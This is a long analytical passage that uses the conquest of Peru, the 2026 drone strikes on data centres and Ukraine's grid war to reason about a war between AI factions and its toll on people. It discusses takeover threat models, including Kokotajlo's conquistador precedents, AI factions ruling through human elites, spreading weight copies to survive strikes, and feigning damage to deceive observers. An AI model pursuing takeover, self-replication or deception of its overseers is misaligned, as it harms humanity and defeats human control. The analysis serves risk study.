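Old World diseases killed far more Andeans than Spaniards because Andeans had no immunity to them. *El impacto de las enfermedades en el mundo andino del siglo XVI* (Cook 1999) estimates that the first epidemic, in the 1520s, killed 30% to 50% of the Andean population, and says this made Pizarro's conquest relatively easy. Cook thinks the disease was probably smallpox and that the emperor Huayna Capac died of it. In the early 1540s Inca record-keepers, who stored information on knotted strings, told a Spanish governor that smallpox had killed the emperor. A Spanish soldier married to an Inca princess described a skin disease that Cook also takes to be smallpox.

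The evidence is weaker than Cook's account suggests. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in Peru before 1558 thin and contradictory, and says that few chronicles clearly state that Huayna Capac died of it. By contrast, Mexico has many independent records of its first outbreak in 1520. Cook himself notes that some later Peruvian accounts are so alike that their writers must have borrowed heavily. But the disagreement is mostly about what happened before Pizarro arrived, and nobody doubts that the population fell steeply afterwards.

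Cook also produced the best-known population figures. *Población indígena del Perú*, from Peru's central bank (BCRP), reprints his lowest series, which the table below shows beside the main epidemics he lists.

| Year | Indigenous population of Peru, lowest series | Epidemics in the following decade | Events in the following decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1520 | 3.30 million | smallpox, 1524-28 | Huayna Capac dies |
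| 1530 | 2.74 million | measles, 1531-33 | Pizarro's conquest, Manco's siege, Las Salinas |
| 1540 | 2.19 million | typhus and pneumonic plague, 1546 | Chupas, Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt |
| 1550 | 1.80 million | influenza, measles and smallpox, 1557-58 | Sayri Túpac leaves Vilcabamba |
| 1560 | 1.51 million | smallpox, 1566-69 | Titu Cusi makes peace with Spain |
| 1570 | 1.29 million | none listed before 1582 | Spain conquers Vilcabamba |

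The population in 1520 is the most disputed figure. Cook's highest estimate is about 9 million, and other scholars' minimum figures are 3 to 4 million. By 1570 the population had fallen by 61% if it began at 3.3 million, or by 86% if it began at 9 million. Estimates for the whole Andean region from Venezuela to Bolivia vary even more. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, lists estimates of 4.5 million (Rosenblat), 6.1 million (Steward), 15.7 million (Denevan) and 30 to 37.5 million (Dobyns). She thinks the lowest estimates for the Americas are untenable, though most researchers would not accept the highest either.

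The low series also fits badly with Cook's own account of the first epidemic. It falls by only 17% between 1520 and 1530, when he thinks 30% to 50% of Andeans died. Cook worked backwards from later Spanish censuses, which could easily smooth out a sudden early drop, so the true starting population may well have been higher.

Even on the lowest series, the number of Andeans per Spaniard fell during the civil wars, from about 550 in the early 1540s to about 200 by the mid-1550s. In the formula for exhaustion, *h*, the share of strength that the weaker party loses, was about a quarter on this crude count. The Spaniards' *f* was negative because their numbers had doubled. Strength did not depend on numbers alone, and most Andeans never fought for Manco, but the Spaniards were clearly not wearing out faster than the people they ruled.

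Newson explains why the population did not recover as European populations did after epidemics. The diseases kept returning and killed many adults of childbearing age, while Spanish rule took land and labour from villages and broke up families. She dates the start of Peru's recovery to the second half of the eighteenth century. In Cook's low series, the coast lost 80% of its people between 1520 and 1570 and the highlands lost 49%. Spanish ships landed on the coast, so the Spaniards' supply line ran through the part of Peru where resistance would have been hardest to organise.

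### What the Inca gained

The Inca kept an independent state in Vilcabamba for 35 years, compared with about 21 years of independence for Poland between the world wars. Its territory was small and poor, but the mountains and forest made it hard to attack, and the Spaniards were often fighting each other. The Inca raided travellers on the road between Cuzco and Lima, which gave the Spaniards a reason to offer terms.

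The Inca also learned to fight in new ways. Spanish cavalry had routed much larger Inca forces on open ground, so Manco's generals ambushed Spaniards in narrow valleys and rolled boulders onto them. At Ollantaytambo the defenders flooded the plain to stop the horses. Manco learned to ride, and his men used captured swords and some captured guns, for which prisoners prepared the powder. This narrowed the gap in weapons, but the Inca never made steel or guns in quantity and depended on what they could capture.

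Sayri Túpac left Vilcabamba in the late 1550s in exchange for a pardon and a rich estate near Cuzco. His half-brother Titu Cusi stayed and negotiated with the Spaniards for years. In the Treaty of Acobamba of 1566, he accepted the Spanish king's authority and admitted missionaries. In return, the Spaniards let him keep Vilcabamba and agreed that his son could marry the heiress to Sayri Túpac's estate. Titu Cusi died in 1571, and a few months later Inca warriors killed a Spanish envoy. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army of Spaniards and Andean allies, which captured the last ruler, Túpac Amaru. Toledo had him beheaded in Cuzco in September 1572.

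By then Peru had been free of major Spanish civil wars for almost two decades, so Toledo could concentrate on Vilcabamba. The Inca had used the years of Spanish fighting to survive, but had not rebuilt an army that could defeat the Spanish when they were united. People who found a refuge during a war between AI factions might also be conquered once one faction had won.

### The conquistadors in the debate about AI takeover

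Some AI safety writers use the conquistadors as evidence about how an AI could take over. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) responds to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Its three cases are Pizarro, Hernán Cortés in Mexico, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each won with a small force that had somewhat better technology and, Kokotajlo thinks, more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

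Kokotajlo was astonished that the conquerors won while fighting among themselves. Cortés even defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him and added the survivors to his own army. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited such divisions, and suggests that the Spaniards were "united in the ways that mattered". He expects AIs to conquer the world in a similar way, "even while competing fiercely with each other".

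The Peruvian case partly supports him, since Almagro and the Pizarros both attacked Manco between their own battles. But it also suggests an explanation that depends less on the Spaniards' skill, which is that they had a common king who could replace their leaders and pardon their soldiers. AI factions with opposed goals might have no such authority over them, unless they built one, as the AIs in Veld's scenario do with Consensus-1. Manco also tried to exploit the Spaniards' divisions, but failed partly because he trusted the wrong Spaniards.

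Most of the criticism concerned disease. Matthew Barnett argued that epidemics had wrecked the American empires, so their defeat showed little about what a small advantage in technology or strategy could do. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett thought a society that had lost 90% of its people would hardly function, because its chain of command would collapse. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading several history books.

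The caveat matters more for a war between AI factions than for Kokotajlo's original claim, because such a war would produce chaos. In Peru in 1532, a small, organised group from outside the disaster gained from the chaos. People would be inside the disaster, as the Andeans were. An aligned AI with its own protected hardware would be better placed to do what Pizarro did.

Readers also discussed how so few Spaniards could control so many people. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. One reader pointed out that the peoples of the Americas were often enemies who sought allies against each other, so the Spaniards were joining local wars. The same reader added that the Spaniards initially ruled through local elites and kept existing systems of tribute and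 forced labour. On this reading, an AI faction could govern through leaders like Paullu without having to defeat humanity as a whole, and people would fight on both sides of a war between factions.

The essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, written with GPT-4's help, is more hopeful. It argues that Cortés attacked early because he feared another Spaniard would conquer the Aztecs first, and that the Aztecs could have beaten him. AI factions afraid of their rivals might also attack before they were ready and need human allies, which would give people a chance to win or at least bargain. The essay also warns that an AI unsure of victory would have more reason to use terror than one that could win easily.

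Events in Peru support the claim that conquerors can be beaten early more than the hope that their later quarrels will help the conquered. Manco came closest to driving the Spaniards out in 1536, when they were few and still united. By the time they fought each other at Las Salinas, his army had gone home and he was hiding in the mountains.

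## Strikes on data centres in 2026

Spain could replace the men who died in Peru's civil wars, but an AI faction would have to replace chips and the buildings that house them. Until 2026, no war had shown how many of these a faction might lose. That year Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all struck data centres. Doug Madory, who leads internet analysis at the security company Infoblox, calls 2026 the first year in which drone strikes on data centres became commonplace. Stokel-Walker interviewed him for *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article that a Ukrainian news agency published in translation.

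### The strikes

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site in Bahrain, though Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran was aiming at it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and another drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* describes a strategy of countering military strength with economic pain. The United States also struck a data centre in Iran.

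Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres some weeks before October, and its defence ministry claimed the centres processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army. According to Volný's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*, drones damaged sites belonging to MiroHost, Parkovyi, Datagroup and Vodafone Ukraine. Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, a company often compared to Google, and then against other Russian firms.

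| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran | Amazon, two sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain | Outages across the region and permanent loss of some data |
| 23 September | Russia | MiroHost, Kyiv | Site destroyed |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
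| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir region | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Site still under construction, and the bank says its services kept running |
| 18 October | Ukraine | A St Petersburg site that serves the social network VKontakte | Extent of damage unclear |

The first Yandex strike may not have been aimed at the data centre, because a foundry on the same industrial estate in Sasovo works for the arms industry. But drones hit two more Yandex sites within three days, and President Zelensky said that Ukraine was hitting the company in response to Russia's strikes. NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money* adds that the United States had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian energy sites, which made data centres a new target. They were also easy to hit, since Russia is too large for its air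 defences to cover, as Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*.

### How a data centre fails

The Indian newspaper Mint notes that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a data centre even if its servers are intact. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. According to América TeVé, a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage.

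In the Gulf, the drones damaged equipment and interrupted the power supply. They also set off the fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

Smoke can ruin machines that neither fire nor water has reached. The Russian outlet T-invariant asked four computing specialists about the Yandex strikes, and Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished their explanation. Yandex cools its servers with fans that draw in outside air through filters, and if a building is on fire, the fans can draw in soot too. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, and the lines on a circuit board are so close together that fine particles can bridge them. The boards then short-circuit and burn out, and other products of the fire corrode the connectors. The specialists said liquid cooling would offer more protection. Yandex announced in the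 summer that it had begun to introduce it, but they doubted that the company had converted every site.

How long an outage lasts depends on which of these has happened. A site that has lost only its transformers or pumps can replace them and restart the same chips. Cleaning off soot could take months, according to the T-invariant article. Fakti.bg's *Yandex attacks* reports that sources of the newspaper Kommersant expected replacement equipment for Yandex to take up to six months to arrive. Leonid Yuldashev, a specialist at the internet-freedom organisation eQualitie, told the same reporters that building a new data centre takes two to three years.

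A faction may therefore have lost much less than it seems to have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strikes stop 90% of a faction's compute but destroy only a third of the chips in the buildings they shut down. The faction is left with 10% of its compute, but returns to 70% once it restores power and cooling. Anyone hoping to exploit its weakness has only until the repairs are finished, unless they reach the buildings first. If soot had ruined all the chips in those buildings, they would have until the faction could replace the chips.

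The 2026 strikes are weaker evidence of how easily one AI faction could hit another's data centres, because AI factions would probably guard their compute closely. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that most security standards for data centres concern intruders on the ground. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, told Stokel-Walker that companies could put screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. But aviation law, which AI factions would not care about, usually forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, and some newer drones use no radio signal that could be jammed.

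### Why spare sites were not enough

Cloud companies guard against breakdowns by spreading work over several sites. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that one failure leaves the others running. This works well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of being down on a given day, all three would be down together about one day in a million. But an enemy can hit all of them on the same night. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, says that standard redundancy failed in the Gulf because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

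On 15 September Amazon said it had permanently lost the customer data in one Emirati zone and in every zone in Bahrain, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Six months after the strikes, it had still not finished trying to recover data in the other two Emirati zones. Mint and América TeVé describe a narrower loss, covering two of the damaged facilities. If Meduza's account is right, Bahrain lost far more than early reports of a single damaged site suggested.

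Six months is a long time for one of the world's richest companies, but it is a poor guide to how fast a determined owner could repair a site, because Amazon could serve its customers from other regions and had little reason to rush expensive chips back into range of Iranian drones.

Yandex has six large data centres, or five by NDTV's count, and it regularly practised for the loss of one by switching it off and moving its work to the rest. With six equal sites, five can carry the whole load if each normally runs at no more than 5/6 of its capacity, or 83%. To survive losing three, the sites would have to run at half capacity or less, and the company would have to pay for twice the hardware it used. Ukraine hit three data centres in four days, and after the third strike Yandex's cloud storage switched to an emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that no spare capacity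 was left. The availability of Yandex's storage fell by 70%, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Rusové ztrácejí přístup k úložištím, e-mailům i mapám, kolabují služby*.

An AI faction that expected a war could keep more capacity idle than Yandex did, but that would leave fewer chips for research, weapons or anything else that might help it win. Evenly matched factions would be under the most pressure to use all their capacity.

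### Did Yandex lose its supercomputers?

Yandex trained its language models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in the Vladimir region. Strikes shut down both sites. Chervonenkis ranked 19th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers when it was new in 2021, and it has since dropped into the second hundred.

The four specialists T-invariant interviewed were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity, and T-invariant concluded that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers. Yandex at first refused to say whether the attack had affected them, and said it could not yet confirm that the equipment in Sasovo was recoverable. It has since said that the supercomputers were unharmed and had been moved.

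Neither account is well supported. The specialists reasoned from the cooling system and the fires, and Meduza does not report that any of them inspected the machines. Yandex knows the truth but has reason to reassure its customers and shareholders, as its share price had already fallen by about 4% after the first strike. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* retells a Politico report in which Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on cybersecurity policy, said that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, although he assumed it was considerable because two sites were still out of service. A new speed test of any of the three machines would be much better evidence than either side has offered.

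If the specialists are right, a few drones disabled the most powerful of Russia's publicly known supercomputers, possibly without hitting any racks. T-invariant thinks replacing the machines could take years, since they use Nvidia chips that American sanctions keep Russia from buying openly. If Yandex is right, a company under attack can move several thousand chips to safety, and damage to its sites is a poor guide to how much compute it has lost. An AI faction would have reason to pretend to be ruined to avoid further attack, or to pretend to be intact to deter one. People trying to judge whether they had a chance to regain control would face the same uncertainty as Yandex's observers.

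### Copies survive where hardware does not

A Russian strike destroyed MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. The company's staff were safe in a shelter elsewhere. The strike affected only about one in 20 of MiroHost's customers, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

The data that Amazon could not restore existed only at the damaged sites. The company said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Yandex reportedly lost 2.84% of its customers' data, a small share but a serious loss for anyone who had no other copy. A man in Yekaterinburg who kept a lifetime of photographs on Yandex's servers told Meduza that some of the files no longer opened.

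CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* contrasts data, which can move fairly easily, with data centres, which cannot. The contrast is especially strong for AI. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which fit on one disk and take less than half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit connection. The weights can also stay the same for months, so an old copy is as good as a new one, unlike a backup of a bank's records, which change every second.

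Suppose a war destroys 90% of all data centres, chosen at random. A faction that keeps one copy of its model in each of ten data centres has a 65% chance that at least one copy survives (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With copies in 50 data centres, the chance is 99.5%. The faction can still expect to lose 90% of its hardware, however many copies it makes. War between AI factions could therefore reduce what a faction can do, but would be very unlikely to wipe it out.

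Some early reports claimed that the Yandex strikes had crippled Russia's automated accounts, or bots, on the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that the bot traffic had moved to other hosts. The owners of the lost photographs, by contrast, could do nothing.

People could also benefit from copying, because a copy of an aligned AI on a disk in a safe would survive a war as easily as a copy of a hostile one.

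### If no country is safe

A copy is useful only if there is somewhere to run it. MiroHost kept its customers online because it had reserved capacity in three countries that Russia was not bombing, and Amazon could send its customers to regions that Iran could not reach. Russia had fewer options because its law requires companies to store data inside the country, and Tom's Hardware judges that allies such as Belarus, North Korea and Iran could offer little computing capacity. Moving to China would be slow and complicated.

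Yandex advised its customers to rent servers from three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. Within about a week, Ukraine struck a data centre that serves VKontakte, which belongs to the same company as VK Cloud. VK Cloud has two zones in Kazakhstan, and Yandex has had servers there since 2024, so Russian companies could use some servers abroad if the law allowed it. Klimarev, an internet expert quoted by América TeVé, predicted that the strikes would push many large Russian companies to move data out of the country.

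In a world war between AI factions, every owner of a damaged site would be looking for spare capacity at the same time, when most capacity would be damaged. If the world's data centres normally run at 60% of capacity, a local war that destroyed 5% of them would leave more than enough to take over all the work. A world war that destroyed 90% would leave enough for only a sixth of the work, even if every file survived. The remaining capacity would give the factions something else to fight over. People would be less able than the factions to claim a share, unless the surviving sites happened to be in places that people held.

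A neutral country with large data centres would change this a good deal. MiroHost's experience suggests that even a modest reserve outside the war can keep most of an organisation running, and a faction could arrange one in advance. The other factions would want to find and destroy it, which gives them a reason to attack neutral countries.

### Who bore the loss

Yandex runs taxis, food delivery, maps, email, a payment service and a bank, and many other companies rent its servers. The strikes interrupted its own services and those of banks, retailers and news sites. They also disrupted the websites of Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon. A company that makes glucose monitors for people with diabetes reported disruption. Problems spread to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Armenia, Belarus and Serbia.

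NBC News interviewed people who could not access their money for days. One, a young mother in St Petersburg, could not pay her rent or buy food for her child for four days. Others could not get into their homes because their digital door keys had stopped working. Taxi drivers could not withdraw their earnings. Journal de l'Économie's *Des Russes privés de leurs comptes bancaires et appartements* includes an interview with a woman who, like her mother and grandmother, had lost access to her account.

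The strikes disrupted daily life for millions of Russians. NDTV's headline claim that millions had no access to money goes further than the interviews, in which NBC found three people locked out for days. Most services were coming back within a week or two, and Yandex said none of its employees had been hurt. The disruption was much milder than losing electricity, heat or food, but anyone trying to organise something at the time could not have relied on email, payments or transport.

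The strikes may have been partly meant to hurt civilians. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House says the Ukrainian campaign aims to make ordinary Russians understand they are at war. An AI faction would have no such reason to shut down people's banks, but it might do so anyway if its rival's software ran in the same buildings. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data centre becomes a legitimate target if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. A cloud site that runs a bank, a hospital and an army's software could meet that test. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank, still thinks the attacks on data centres probably break international law.

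People would lose less if the factions ran their systems in their own buildings. Strikes on those buildings would not disrupt payments or transport unless the attackers also cut shared power lines. The factions would then lose a much larger share of their strength than people would. The situation in Russia was close to the opposite, because both the army and the public depended on a few Russian companies. The state had blocked foreign services to push people towards domestic ones.

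### Larger and better-defended targets

The three Yandex supercomputers had a combined peak speed of about 70 petaflops, or 70,000 trillion calculations a second. Each of their A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs roughly 19 trillion calculations a second, so the three machines had fewer than 4,000 chips in total. The leading American developers use hundreds of thousands of newer chips. Ukraine struck Sberbank's site in Balakovo, which was to house much of the bank's AI work, before it was finished. Nobody has yet bombed a data centre of the kind that trains the most capable models.

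Large data centres may be easier to cripple in one way, because there are so few of them. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns of an economy that depends on a few dozen enormous sites, which governments would have to defend against sabotage, hacking and missiles. Companies could move some of the work to many small sites near their users, but Mint notes that these cannot replace the large clusters needed to train advanced models. A faction that scattered its chips to protect them could therefore keep running its existing models, but would struggle to train better ones until it could bring the chips together again. Underground and orbital data centres would avoid this trade-off, but both face large technical and commercial obstacles.

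The attackers in 2026 were also governments with limited aims. Iran wanted to impose economic costs, and Ukraine wanted to respond to Russian strikes and make Russians feel the war. Neither tried to destroy all of its enemy's compute, and the companies they hit were not fighting back. If two AI factions each depended on compute to survive, both would have far more reason to continue after the third strike. Yandex's other three large sites had still not been hit on 12 October, and a faction at war would probably have attacked those next.

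## What a large war does to people: Ukraine's power system and famine models

The strikes on Yandex locked some people out of their bank accounts for a few days. Strikes on power stations, which warring factions would also have reason to attack, do far more harm. The best evidence of what such a campaign does to people comes from Ukraine, whose power system Russia has attacked since 2022.

### Ukraine's lost power stations

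Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of power stations that it could run on demand, according to *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged half of this capacity in the first year. Ukraine then went through a cycle of repairs and new attacks.

| Time | Generating capacity Ukraine could use |
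|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2024-25 | 15 GW |
| Expected before the winter of 2025-26 | 17.6 GW |
| Lowest levels in the winter of 2025-26 | 10.5-12 GW |

The last row comes from *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026), which may count some plants differently from the IEA. The paper estimates that Ukrainians needed about 18 GW at the coldest times, so before imports, supply fell short of peak demand by a third or more. In the worst weeks, some outages lasted more than 24 hours. On 8 February 2026, the average region had no power for almost 12 hours, and by early March the average had fallen below two hours a day.

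By then Russia had struck the energy system 5,796 times, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. The system never collapsed completely. Bombing a national grid is therefore a slow way to turn off a particular data centre, especially one with its own generators. Factions that tried it could leave millions of people cold long before they stopped each other's computers.

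### Heat, water and health

The winter of 2025-26 was the first in which Russia disrupted heating on a large scale in several major cities. Many Ukrainian apartment blocks get hot water for their radiators from central plants that also generate electricity. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, reports that about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment blocks several times lost heat for days, which affected some 2 million people. Many flats cooled to as little as 12°C. Building managers had to drain the radiators, and when hot water returned, pipes often burst and flooded the flats below. In early February Russia destroyed the Darnytska plant, leaving about 1,100 blocks with no heat supply.

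Power, water and heat also fail separately. *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (Harasym, 2026) analysed replies from 170 Kyiv residents, some of whom had electricity but no running water or working lift. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, so they may have had more trouble than most people. *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* (Singh, 2026) cites UN human rights monitors, who found that the attacks have disrupted healthcare and schools as well as heat and water.

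Engineers can repair much of the damage quickly. Most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large power plant, and OSW says crews can usually repair drone damage within about half a day. Missiles do more lasting harm, and repairs slow down when attacks continue. In November 2026, repairs were taking four days in the region around Kyiv, where more than 203,000 families had lost power (Mukhina 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). Ukraine had shielded only a third of its transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or enter homes.

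More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. UA.News reported figures from interviewees who thought critical infrastructure lacked 25% to 30% of the staff it needed.

### What kept Ukraine running

Ukraine protected its most important substations with air defences and kept repair crews and spare equipment ready. Russia did not strike the reactors of the three nuclear plants that Ukraine still operates, which made up about half of the country's capacity in 2025. Small local systems were also hard to knock out. At Mykolaiv's water utility, 38 kilowatts of solar panels and a 205-kilowatt-hour battery kept pumps running through a 12-hour blackout in January. Zaporizhzhia installed four small gas-fired plants for its water utility and hospitals. In Kyiv west of the river, small boiler houses kept working when the big plants failed.

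A town that hoped to outlast a war between AI factions could copy most of this, but it would need to get the equipment before the war began. Ukraine bought much of its equipment abroad, including more than €2.5 billion worth of batteries by September 2025. The European Union has sent almost 10,000 generators and moved an entire power plant from Lithuania, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026).

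Imports from neighbouring countries covered about 20% of Ukraine's electricity consumption in the winter months. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) says the import limit has risen from 1.7 GW to 2.45 GW. In January the government let wholesale prices rise, and average imports increased from 0.775 GW to over 1.7 GW. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop selling electricity to Ukraine unless Russian oil flowed to them through Ukraine again, though neither stopped. In a world war between AI factions, a country with working power stations would have much more influence over its neighbours than Hungary and Slovakia had over Ukraine.

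Ukraine entered the winter of 2026-27 with the same problem. In late November, some regions had no power for up to 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW* reports three winter forecasts by the think tank DiXi Group.

| Forecast | Largest shortage | Share of hours with a shortage |
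|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, no major new damage | 2.57 GW | 8% |
| Heavier attacks | 5.67 GW | 68% |
| Heavier attacks and three days at -20°C | 6.67 GW | not given |

The forecasts leave out some of the effects of damaged transmission lines. After a large attack on 20 November, Ukraine's nuclear plants had to cut their output because the grid could not carry it (Fakti.bg, *Ukraine has completely halted electricity exports*). Electricity imports the next day were about 3.5 times higher. However, according to the IEA, imports cannot cover the whole shortage even at favourable prices (RBC-Ukraine, *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы*, 2026).

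In November the power company DTEK restored electricity to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*. Kyiv and any four Ukrainian regions together have fewer households than that, so the figure must count many homes more than once.

Ukraine's experience is fairly encouraging for the survival condition. At the worst point, it had lost more than two thirds of its generating capacity, yet it still had a government, fought a large war and commissioned about 900 megawatts of small new power plants in a few months. But outsiders supplied power, equipment and money throughout, and Ukraine imported almost all its petrol and diesel after Russia damaged its main refinery. If every country were at war or under attack, there might be nobody to send such help.

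### From soot to famine

Ukraine has remained a large grain exporter, so its experience is weak evidence about mass hunger. The largest estimates of deaths from hunger come from models of nuclear war. When a city burns, some of the smoke may rise above the rain clouds into the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years and block sunlight. A war between AI factions could have the same effect even without nuclear weapons if it set fire to enough cities and oil facilities.

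The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They considered six war scenarios that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The five smaller wars were between India and Pakistan, and the largest was between the United States and Russia.

1. A climate model calculated how much sunlight, warmth and rain would be left in each year after the war.
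2. A crop model turned this into harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and another model estimated the fish catch.
3. The researchers converted the food into calories for each country. They assumed that international trade stopped and that people ate their stored food in the first year.
4. Where there was too little for everyone, they supposed that the food went to as many people as it could keep alive, and that the rest died by the end of the second year.

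| Soot | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The world's crop calories fall by about 7% in the smallest war modeled, and by about 90% within three or four years in the largest. The famine kills far more people than the bombs do, and most of the people who starve live in countries that nobody attacked.

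The 255 million deaths in the smallest case depend heavily on the assumption that trade stops. A harvest 7% smaller could still feed everyone if countries shared it, particularly because about a third of the world's crop calories now feed animals. If 90% of the harvest were lost, sharing could not save most people. The model leaves out some ways to adapt, such as planting hardier crops or making food in factories. But it also leaves out the loss of farmers' fertiliser, fuel and machines, which a large war would probably cause.

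Some places would do much better than others. Australia did best in the model, partly because it grows a lot of wheat, which tolerates cold. New Zealand is often mentioned as another refuge, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines whether it could feed itself if trade stopped. At current levels of production, its frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of what its people need even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. These shortfalls are a reason to prepare, but they don't mean there would be a famine, because New Zealand could grow more of these crops or keep animals on grass.

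### How much soot would rise?

These death tolls depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, because rain soon washes out smoke that stays lower down. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause significant global cooling. Alan Robock and others who had predicted severe cooling replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation was too short for a large firestorm to develop. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the result depended strongly on how much fuel the cities contained.

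The dispute greatly affects the estimated number of deaths. If a war between the United States and Russia lifted 5 million tonnes of soot instead of 150 million, it would produce about as much as the smallest war in the table. In the same model, famine would then kill roughly 255 million people instead of 5.3 billion.

In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies traced the effects from weapons and fires to crops and societies and found large uncertainties throughout. They called for better data and comparisons between models instead of settling on one death toll. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of ways humanity could die out, reports both sides of the dispute and considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

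A war between AI factions might also burn different things. Data centres contain less flammable material than cities, but refineries and oil depots contain a lot, and a faction would have reason to attack them to stop its rival's generators and trucks.

### Farming without industry

People could also go hungry if the sky stayed clear but industry stopped. *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021) describes how farmers use electricity to irrigate fields and to dry and mill grain, and how food spoils without refrigeration. In 2012, electricity provided about a fifth of the energy used in American crop production. Farming also depends on factories for nitrogen fertiliser and on diesel for tractors.

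Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, several of them from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), estimated in 2024 how much yields of four main crops would fall if the world lost its electricity and industry. In the first year, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields would fall by 15% to 37%. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below today's. Some areas of Europe, North and South America and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use less machinery and fertiliser.

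People might in principle survive losing 40% of the harvest if they ate the grain that now goes to animals. But someone would have to carry that grain from the farms to the cities, with little diesel and probably no working payment system. So the number of deaths would depend at least as much on transport and government as on the harvest.

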